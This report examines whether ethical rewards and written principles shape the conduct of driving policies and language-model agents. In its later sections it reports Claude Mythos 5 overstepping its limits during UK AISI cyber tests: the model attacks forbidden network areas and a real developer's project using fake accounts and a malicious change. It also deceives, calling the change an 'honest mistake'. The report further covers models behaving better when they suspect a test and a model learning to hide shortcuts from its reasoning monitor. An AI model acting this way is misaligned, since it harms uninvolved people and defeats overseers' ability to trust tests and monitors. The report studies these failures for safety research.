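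A reward can also fail by penalising crashes and rewarding nothing else. *DriveVLM-RL* includes a comparison policy that lost a point for a crash and scored zero for everything else. On the test routes it averaged less than half a kilometre per hour, covered about 1.5 m and never reached a destination. Moving earned nothing and risked a crash, so the policy had reason to stay still. Staying still avoids most collisions, but a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the people behind it.

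### Road users whom the reward leaves out

In *DriveVLM-RL*'s test without collision penalties, the written goal about car accidents consisted of two fixed sentences. A model that links images to text compared an overhead view of the road with each. The reward rose when the view resembled a clear road without car accidents and fell when it resembled "Two cars have collided with each other on the road."

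| Source of the reward | Recent practice drives with a vehicle or obstacle collision | Recent practice drives that hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Total collisions with these people in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth driving | 81% | 33% | 556 |
| Two sentences about car accidents | 17% | 34% | 608 |
| *DriveVLM-RL*'s own method | 23% | 27% | 476 |

Of the three policies, the one trained on sentences about cars was the best at avoiding cars and the worst at avoiding everyone else. An engineer who tested them only against other vehicles would have picked it as the safest.

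*DriveVLM-RL*'s own method adds a detector for eleven kinds of road user: people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight animals, including elephants and giraffes. When the detector finds one, a larger model describes the danger in words, and the reward falls if the camera image matches the description. The researchers present this as learning to protect people without an explicit penalty. There is no explicit penalty for collisions, but the researchers still decided whose safety counted when they chose what to put on the detector's list. The benefit is also uncertain, because more than a quarter of recent drives still hit someone, and the total of 476 varied by about 176 over three training runs.

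### Situations that the training data leaves out

A policy can also fail people its designers meant to protect because it never practised the situation. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) studied this in a network that learned without any reward, by imitating a rule-based expert program on about 500,000 samples of simulated driving. The network received a list of objects instead of camera images, so the researchers could move an object and see how the planned path changed. It drove well by the usual measures, with a higher driving score on one popular benchmark than any earlier learned planner.

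The training data contained only successful drives, so the network had no examples of a crash or the moments just before one. In many test drives it kept accelerating after a collision, often into further ones. The scoring system could even reward this, because a car that pushed its way clear could finish the route and gain more points than it lost. Most people would say that a driver should stop after a crash, but Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that the data doesn't specify the right behaviour.

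The network had a subtler problem with overtaking. The expert pulled out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane was clear, so the network learned to treat a turned car as a sign that the lane was clear. The researchers rotated the car by hand in four scenes where oncoming traffic made overtaking unsafe. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. The network had copied the expert's good habit without learning the reason for it, and in effect p fell to almost zero once the car had turned.

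The network had also learned very little about roadworks. When the researchers moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the network still planned a detour as if the site were in the car's own lane. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign, it planned to drive straight on.

Reinforcement learning would avoid some of these failures, because a policy trained by trial and error can learn from its many crashes. But it can practise only the situations its simulator contains, and it learns slowly from rare accidents, as Mobileye's variance argument showed.

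Gerstenecker and colleagues also made a small ethical decision when they prepared the data. In some scenes, an emergency vehicle crosses a junction without having right of way, and the expert sometimes calculated that it could go before the emergency vehicle. The researchers considered this undesirable and added rules to prevent it. Going first may well have been safe, and a crash penalty alone would not teach a car to give way in that case, so somebody had to decide that it should.

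### Three cars and one reward

Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, studied a case where there is often no safe option. Three vehicles drive in a line at 18 to 22 m/s, 5 to 10 m apart, which is far closer than responsibility-sensitive safety would allow. The front vehicle brakes hard for an obstacle and warns the others by radio. The middle vehicle can start braking after 0.5 seconds and the rear one after 0.8 seconds. The policy controls only the middle vehicle, which can brake at up to 7 m/s², while the other two brake at 6 m/s².

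Braking as hard as possible makes things worse for the vehicle behind. Suppose three vehicles are in a line with 7 m gaps, the middle one doing 18 m/s and the other two doing 20 m/s. If the middle vehicle brakes at 7 m/s², it would stop about 8 m short of the front one, but the rear one hits it first, at about 5 m/s. If it brakes at 5.2 m/s² instead and uses the free road ahead, the first impact from behind is at only about 2 m/s. The middle vehicle can't avoid a collision however it brakes, because the rear vehicle needs 2 m more road to stop than there is.

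Wang and colleagues measure harm from the masses of the two vehicles and the speed u at which they close on each other:

$$H_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\,u^2, \qquad H_B = \frac{m_A}{m_A + m_B}\,u^2, \qquad H_A + H_B = u^2$$

The lighter vehicle suffers more, but the masses cancel when the two harms are added. They compared four ways of braking in 10,000 random simulations:

| Middle vehicle's braking | Runs with a collision | Average harm |
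|---|---|---|
| As hard as possible | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Formula: the constant rate with the least total harm | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Learned with SAC, backed by the formula | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Learned with PPO, backed by the formula | 59.7% | 5.6 |

SAC (soft actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The learned policies could vary their braking from moment to moment, while the formula had to keep to one rate. "Backed by the formula" refers to a run-time procedure in which a program predicts the harm from the learned policy and from the formula when the warning arrives, then uses the one with less predicted harm. This works very well in a simulation where the program knows exactly how the other vehicles will brake, but a real car would have to estimate that.

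A well-informed selfish driver would not choose hard braking, which the paper calls the "non-ethical" strategy. The vehicles in the study weighed 4.5, 5.5 and 5.9 tonnes, so the middle one suffered about half the harm in any collision, front or back. A policy that minimised only the harm to its own vehicle would therefore have ranked its options in nearly the same order as one that minimised total harm. Most of the improvement over hard braking seems to come from better planning, but the study did not train a selfish policy to check this.

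Selfishness would matter more if the vehicles were less alike. Suppose a 1.5-tonne car is between a motorcycle that weighs 250 kg with its rider and a 20-tonne lorry behind. By the same formula, hitting the motorcycle at 10 m/s would do slightly less harm to the car's occupants than being hit by the lorry at 4 m/s (14.3 against 14.9), so a selfish car would hit the motorcycle. A car that counted harm to everyone would let the lorry hit it, because the total harm would be 16 rather than 100.

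Minimising total harm doesn't determine who suffers it. In one of the paper's test scenes, the middle vehicle was 5 m behind the front one and 9 m ahead of the rear one. The PPO policy sped up and then braked as hard as possible, which kept more distance from the vehicle behind. The SAC policy braked almost throughout and kept more distance from the one in front. Both policies had trained with the same reward. If the situation became worse than expected, the PPO policy would tend to endanger the people in front, and the SAC policy the people behind.

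Nobody chose between these groups. If the reward weights the two collisions equally, a harm of 4 in front and 1 behind is penalized as much as the reverse, so the choice can depend on details of the learning algorithm. A tester who looked only at average harm would see almost no difference between 5.7 and 5.6. But a manufacturer might prefer the policy that stays clear of the vehicle in front, even if the other were equally safe overall, because the driver behind usually gets the blame for a rear-end crash. This is only one scene, and in another that Wang and colleagues examined, the two policies behaved alike.

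A PPO policy whose training was stopped early crashed less often than the formula in 5,000 runs (74.7% against 85.3%) but did more harm on average (12.2 against 9.9). Its harm per crash was about 16, compared with 12 for the formula. Someone choosing between the two by crash rate alone would have picked the more harmful system. With the formula as a backup, the same policy crashed in 59.9% of runs and its average harm fell to 7.4, because the two methods tended to fail in different scenes.

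### Who should decide a dilemma?

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue that people must make such choices in advance because machines cannot make ethical decisions. A computer manipulates numbers without understanding what they stand for, and Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone could reduce a concept like dignity to a calculation. They would drop the idea of an artificial moral agent and aim for a machine that does as little harm as possible.

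They still think designers must consider ethics. They imagine a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, but it still discriminates, and its designers should have prevented this. The same could be said of a braking policy that happens to protect the people in front.

Evans and colleagues think a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once in normal driving, so it doesn't have to choose between people. They reserve "tactical ethics" for unavoidable collisions and risky manoeuvres that set one person's safety against another's. Here, people choose a "profile", a rule for settling competing claims. One such profile protects the road user with the strongest claim unless the risk to the car's passenger is severe. The strength of a claim depends on how badly the person would be hurt and on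 a weight called a valence, which reflects what the public finds acceptable.

An earlier version of their planner gave every collision the same fixed penalty, so it avoided a pedestrian no more strongly than a lorry. The new version multiplies the penalty by a weight for the road user involved. If every available action leads to a collision, the planner switches to expected harm, calculated from the change in each person's speed, how vulnerable they are and the probability of each outcome. It then applies the chosen profile. One set of profiles, based on Rawls, forbids the car to break traffic law or to endanger uninvolved people, for instance by driving onto the pavement.

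This division of labour is sensible whether or not machines can understand ethics, since a designer who thought they could might still want people to choose the profile. The boundary between normal driving and dilemmas is harder to defend. Overtaking a cyclist shifts a small risk from one person to another long before any collision becomes unavoidable, and Wu and colleagues' aggressive traffic similarly shifted risk onto the rule-based car. Evans and colleagues partly concede this, because their weights also apply to how closely the car approaches people in ordinary driving.

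The valences used by Evans and colleagues also need close scrutiny, because the possible criteria include age group and gender as well as type of road user. Evans and colleagues insist that valences should not measure popularity, but public opinion about whom a car should protect may be prejudiced. Geisslinger and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving personal characteristics out of their harm estimate.

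### What Waymo's record can show

The best evidence from real roads comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis operate in 15 American metropolitan areas. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) cites the company's own analysis, which found 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. Combined with the 82% reduction, this implies roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found a 68% lower crash rate in a study of about 50 million miles.

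The improvement seems even larger for pedestrians. Quartz (2026) reports a 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes for driving up to March. Cars that never get tired and watch in every direction could achieve this without any principle that gives pedestrians priority.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. On Highway 280, another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction incidents. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

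The ban is consistent with the crash figures. A car can have very few collisions and still try to get past a police car, because an attempt that ends without a crash isn't counted.

We cannot tell from the crash record or the ban which behaviour the cars learned. The car on Highway 280 might have treated the patrol vehicles as slow traffic that was safe to pass. It might equally have had a rule about emergency vehicles that was not triggered in this situation, or have learned to give way to them only at junctions. Each case would need a different remedy. Engineers could narrow down the possibilities by replaying the scene in a simulator with ordinary slow cars in place of the patrol vehicles, much as Gerstenecker and colleagues did with their cones.

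## Do written principles change what language-model agents do?

Engineers can't ask a driving policy what it has learned, so they have to replay a scene to find out. Its network has no way to represent a sentence such as "give way to the police". A language model works in text, so a principle can appear in writing in its training data, in its instructions, or in the reasoning it produces while working out what to do.

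Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or run a command. Everything they write becomes input for the next step, so a rule stated in the reasoning can affect the action that follows. But a model that can write a good essay on why theft is wrong may never mention the rule against theft during a long task, and even if it does, the rule may not affect what it does next.

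### Moral rewards in a repeated game

A language model can also learn moral behaviour with no moral text at all. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained one on numerical rewards, much as other researchers train driving agents. They used Gemma2-2b, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters, and had it play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect, and they score as follows:

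| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | Model 3, opponent 3 | Model 0, opponent 4 |
| **Model defects** | Model 4, opponent 0 | Model 1, opponent 1 |

Defecting always earns one point more in the current round, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

The prompt did not name the game or mention cooperation. It called the two moves "action1" and "action2", listed the points, reported what each player had done last time and asked which move would earn the highest score. The model had to reply with a label and no explanation. Tennant and colleagues then trained separate copies on four rewards:

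- **Selfish:** the model's own points.
- **Duty-based:** a penalty of 3 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and zero for anything else.
- **Utilitarian:** both players' points added together.
- **Combined:** the model's own points, minus the duty-based penalty.

Each copy trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every version five times. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. The selfish model learned to defect. The duty-based model almost never defected against a cooperator, and the utilitarian model settled into mutual cooperation.

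Cooperating with tit-for-tat is weak evidence of morality, because a far-sighted selfish player would do it too. Constant defection earns at most 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, while steady cooperation earns 3 per round. The selfish model seems to have learned to look only one round ahead. A selfish model that planned further would have been a harder comparison for the moral rewards, for the same reason that Li and Okhrin's selfish cars were a harder comparison than their standard one.

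The combined reward gives better evidence. Across the five runs, the model trained with it cooperated and defected about equally often, but avoided defecting against cooperators. A model that had merely become more agreeable would not show this pattern. The three-point penalty was also large enough to work, since defecting gains only one point in a round.

### How far the moral rewards carried

The researchers next tested the trained models on four other two-player games with different payoffs. They renamed the moves "action3" and "action4" so that the models couldn't just repeat a label from training. The opponent moved at random. The duty-based model still followed its norm in all four games. It usually defected when the opponent had just defected, which the norm allows, but almost never when the opponent had just cooperated.

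The utilitarian model cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where defecting produced the highest total. This is because cooperating in the training game always raised the total by two points, from 4 to 6 if the opponent cooperated and from 2 to 4 if the opponent defected. A model that always cooperated therefore earned as much in training as one that worked out which move was best for everyone. Tennant and colleagues offer this explanation too, along with the possibility that the model couldn't use the opponent's previous move.

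Constant cooperation also satisfies the duty-based norm, because a player who never defects can't betray anyone. The utilitarian model therefore scored as well on the duty test as the model trained on that norm. Someone who ran only that test might have concluded that the utilitarian model had learned the duty-based norm, which was not part of its training.

Some of what the models learned was tied to the labels "action1" and "action2". When Tennant and colleagues swapped the labels' meanings, behaviour changed because the models could not reverse what they had learned about each label. The models also made similar choices when the original labels appeared in unrelated requests that involved no points. The researchers describe those choices as consistent with the models' moral values, but a habit of favouring one label would produce the same pattern.

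*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too alike to prove that the principle generalises, and that the method trains only the final answer and ignores the reasoning. The first objection seems right, because all five games are small tables of payoffs, and a model could follow its norm in all of them and still deceive a customer. *MoralReason* itself trains the model's moral reasoning directly, which at least gives researchers some reasoning to read.

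In the same study, some models trained on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. They cooperated less during training than models trained only on moral rewards, but the two groups played alike in the later tests. A developer could therefore use a moral reward to correct a model that has learned to play selfishly, at least in games of this size.

### A moral context in the prompt

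A developer who doesn't want to retrain a model can put moral considerations in its instructions. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tests how well this works, using the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the second, each player decides how much money to pay into a shared pot, which grows and is then divided equally. Everyone gains if everyone pays, but each player does best by keeping their own money and taking a share of what the others put in.

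The researchers set these games in situations where a moral norm conflicted with the agent's own gain. They varied the game, the moral context, the opponents' behavior and whether the agent's survival was at risk. The agents often failed to act on the moral context even when it was explicit, particularly when the moral choice meant giving something up.

This is a hard test because the prompt contains both the norm and a reason to break it. The model weighs the moral text against other considerations and can override it, just as a driving policy can accept an ethical penalty if doing so saves enough time. Tennant and colleagues' duty-based models had a similar reason to break their norm, since their prompt asked for the highest score, but they followed it. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show that training works better than instructions. A fair comparison would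 train one copy of a model with the norm as a reward, give another copy the same norm in writing, and have both play the same games.

### Teaching a model its rules

OpenAI developed a method that combines training with written rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety specifications, which set out what a model should refuse, what it should answer and how:

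1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it requests that raise safety issues, with the relevant rules in its instructions, and record its reasoning and answers.
3. Have a second model, which can see the rules, score these records, and keep the good ones.
4. Delete the rules from the instructions and train the first model to produce the same reasoning and answers without them.
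5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the second model's scores as part of the reward.

The fourth step is unusual because the model has to reproduce reasoning that refers to rules it can no longer see, so it learns to recall them. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police can't find him. He writes the request in a simple cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the request and recalls the policy on helping people break the law. It then refuses.

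Earlier methods also used written rules, but at a different stage:

| Method | How training uses written rules | What the model has when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human ratings | Raters may follow written guidelines | Habits |
| Constitutional AI, in OpenAI's description | Another model uses the rules to judge answers | Habits |
| Deliberative alignment | The model trains on reasoning that cites the rules | Habits, and rules that it can recall and reason about |
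| Rules in the prompt | None needed | The text of the rules |

In this report's terms, the first two methods are ethical objectives to the extent that the rules are ethical. Deliberative alignment is meant to teach the model a procedure to use at run time. It would count as explicit by Dennis and Fisher's definition if the model actually considers the rules as part of its decision, though a company's content policy covers much more than right and wrong.

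### Was it the rules or the extra thinking?

In OpenAI's published tests, o1, a model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests, and less likely to refuse harmless ones. The second result matters because a model could score well on the first measure by refusing everything.

The comparison can't show how much the content of the rules contributed. The four models differ in size, training data and general ability, and o1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI blames some earlier safety failures on models having to respond instantly. More time to think and the additional safety examples could each account for part of the improvement.

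Two control runs would separate these explanations. The first would train a copy of the same starting model on the same requests and answers, with equally long reasoning that never cited a rule. If this copy did as well, the rules would not have been needed. The second would train a copy on a specification with some of the rules changed. If the content of the rules governs behaviour, this copy should differ from the model trained on the original rules only on requests that the changed rules cover.

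Models are usually trained to refuse harmful requests outright. *Safety reasoning with guidelines* reports that training models to reason about each request using written guidelines made them much better at resisting kinds of attack that were absent from training. We would expect this result if the models had learned reasons that apply to new cases. But the training introduced the guidelines and the habit of reasoning together, so either could have caused the improvement.

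Teaching a model its rules also leaves earlier behaviour in place. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in these models to the base model, the model before this training.

Anthropic explains the reasons for its models' principles more fully than most developers do. The constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access Claude models mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas the previous version listed standalone principles. The new version keeps a few firm rules for especially high-stakes cases. It also tells Claude to put safety, meaning not undermining human oversight, ahead of its other ethical principles when they conflict, because a model trained today might have flawed values without knowing it.

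Reasons should help in cases that nobody foresaw, as the Andersons argued of principles. But reasons are easier to dispute than rules, so a model that reasons badly can end up rejecting them, which is presumably why the firm rules remain. A developer could test whether explanations help by training two copies of a model on identical good behaviour, giving only one of them the reasons, and comparing the two on unfamiliar cases.

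### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a member of the public during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The institute was running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off.

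XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded, without adequate checks, that the target network used software from a public code project on GitHub, whose owner had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to the project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When an outside developer warned that the change was malicious, the model passed it off as an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to slip the code in again. Nobody approved the change, and the attack ended only when the run reached its length limit.

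This was the worst of several cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that these actions caused no real-world harm.

The disabled filters included classifiers, separate programs that normally block dangerous cyber operations and might well have stopped this attack. The test therefore showed what the model would do when only its training and instructions restrained it.

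The institute mistakenly designed some exercises so that the intended solution went through a part of the network that the instructions explicitly put off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack that part in seven of the ten runs with this error. The written prohibition usually did not stop the model when obeying it meant failing the task, which resembles the result for agents that dropped a moral norm once following it put them at a disadvantage.

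### The same model, asked and acting

One explanation for the attack on the developer is that Mythos 5 mistakenly believed its targets weren't real. During the run, it referred to them as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. A model with sound principles and a false belief about who is real could do great harm, as could a car that follows RSS with a faulty sensor.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by changing the information given to the model. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary to stay within the limit on how much text it can process. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added evidence that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.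 They could make up to 16 such edits. In some runs with each edited summary, they let Mythos 5 continue the task for up to 50 turns, while another program generated realistic responses so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked it directly about the developer and the limits of the test.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits. Its answers improved further with more edits, but the attacks did not become less frequent, and the model still attacked in every run with all 16 edits.

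The false belief therefore can't be the whole explanation. The same summary that led the model to answer correctly when questioned did not change what it did. By the test that Dyrkolbotn and colleagues proposed for outside observers, the theory that Mythos 5 avoids harming real people would have predicted its answers fairly well but would not have predicted its actions at all.

The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK". With this and the 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues stress that it still attacked at all, which is a fair concern. But the drop from every run to 12% is also the largest effect of any written text in the experiment. Sixteen pieces of evidence from which the model could have worked out that it should stop achieved nothing, and a direct order stopped it in 22 runs out of 25. (With so few runs, the true rate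 of attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

The order was an instruction about the task, so the model may have been following instructions without considering the developer. Even so, explicitly telling the model not to attack mostly worked here, whereas relying on it to infer this from the facts and a general principle about harm did not. The seven runs on forbidden networks show that explicit prohibitions can also fail, although one difference is that those prohibitions blocked the intended solution.

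### Why knowing did not lead to stopping

A half-finished task doesn't raise the subject of harm the way a direct question does. Among the runs where a model attacked, the share whose chain of thought mentioned the possibility of real harm ranged from 11% to 57% across the models tested. This suggests that the models could often have applied the principle but didn't consider it.

When the question of whether the developer was real came up, the reasoning was often poor. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the developer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the developer was an AI agent. Many human programmers keep such a file, so its presence doesn't show whether the developer is human. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that the developer was simulated and found none that the developer was real. Mythos 5 used the invalid arguments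 more than any other model in the study.

The errors all favour one conclusion, so they don't look like ordinary confusion. Järviniemi and colleagues consider the pattern evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a model concludes that its plan is acceptable without weighing the evidence properly. They suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they would need details of Anthropic's training to confirm this.

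Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Four were from Anthropic (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) and two were from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

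Timing may also matter. According to XenoSpectrum, models that identified the harm early attacked less, but once an attack had begun they almost never stopped. If so, an ethical check is best made before the agent commits to a plan. A check that runs only when the model happens to consider harm would come too late or not at all. An agent could instead run the institute's question as a fixed step before each serious action, in a separate session that is given the facts but no task to finish, and go ahead only if the answer is acceptable. This would be a run-time ethical procedure in the full sense, and it would draw on a judgement the models can already make, since they often answered that question correctly.

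### When a model suspects a test

Newer models behaved better in the replays. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the seventh model compared, made no attacks. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, but the institute cannot rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test.

The two explanations are hard to separate from attack rates alone. Let s be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test of its behaviour, and let a_test and a_real be its rates of attack when it does and doesn't suspect one. A tester observes only the mixture:

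$$a = s\,a_{\text{test}} + (1-s)\,a_{\text{real}}$$

Suppose two models, one older and one newer, never attack when they suspect a test and attack 40% of the time when they don't (these numbers are invented). If the older model suspects a test in 20% of runs and the newer one in 95%, the older model attacks in 32% of all runs and the newer one in 2%. The newer model looks sixteen times safer, but both would attack 40% of the time in situations they believed were real.

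Järviniemi and colleagues found some support for this worry. Opus 5.5's reasoning referred more often to a possible alignment evaluation, and models that raised this possibility generally didn't attack. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation so often that they couldn't trust the results. UK AISI had met the same difficulty in April 2026 with a more reassuring finding. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute could not rule out that they had recognised the test.

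A model may also attack because it correctly believes that its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt. Its developer could then dismiss the attack as harmless play. The July incident is a strong reason to reject that excuse, because Mythos 5 mistook a real person for a simulated one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

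Training on a written principle may also teach a model to recognize safety tests. Its scores would then rise whether or not the principle governs what it does elsewhere, so higher scores alone can't show that the principle improved the model. Researchers would also have to measure how often each version of the model identifies a situation as a test, as well as how often it misbehaves.

### Can anyone trust the written reasoning?

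Much of this evidence comes from reading chains of thought. A written chain of thought is one of the main attractions of explicit principles in a language model, because it seems to offer the justification that the Andersons wanted from an ethical machine. But the invalid arguments in the Mythos 5 runs were also justifications, and Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such arguments could mislead the programs that companies use to monitor their models. They note that in a separate incident Anthropic investigated, the company's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model rationalized it in its reasoning.

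Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage the model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

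Someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. If the second pair of figures is a share of all shortcuts taken, then for every 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty, the model discussed 888 and took 112 silently. Afterwards it discussed about 346, or 63.6% of a new total of about 544, and took about 198 silently. On this reading, total shortcuts fell by a little under half, but silent ones rose by about three-quarters. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

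The lesson may not fully apply to deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model on reasoning that cites the rules. That method rewards good reasoning, whereas Google accidentally punished bad reasoning, and the two may have different effects. Still, a model that has practised citing a policy might cite it out of habit and refuse for some other reason. Researchers could test this with the institute's technique of editing the text. They would interrupt the model after it recalled a rule, change the rule to permit the request, and let the model continue. If it refused just as often, the original rule would have had little to do with the refusal.
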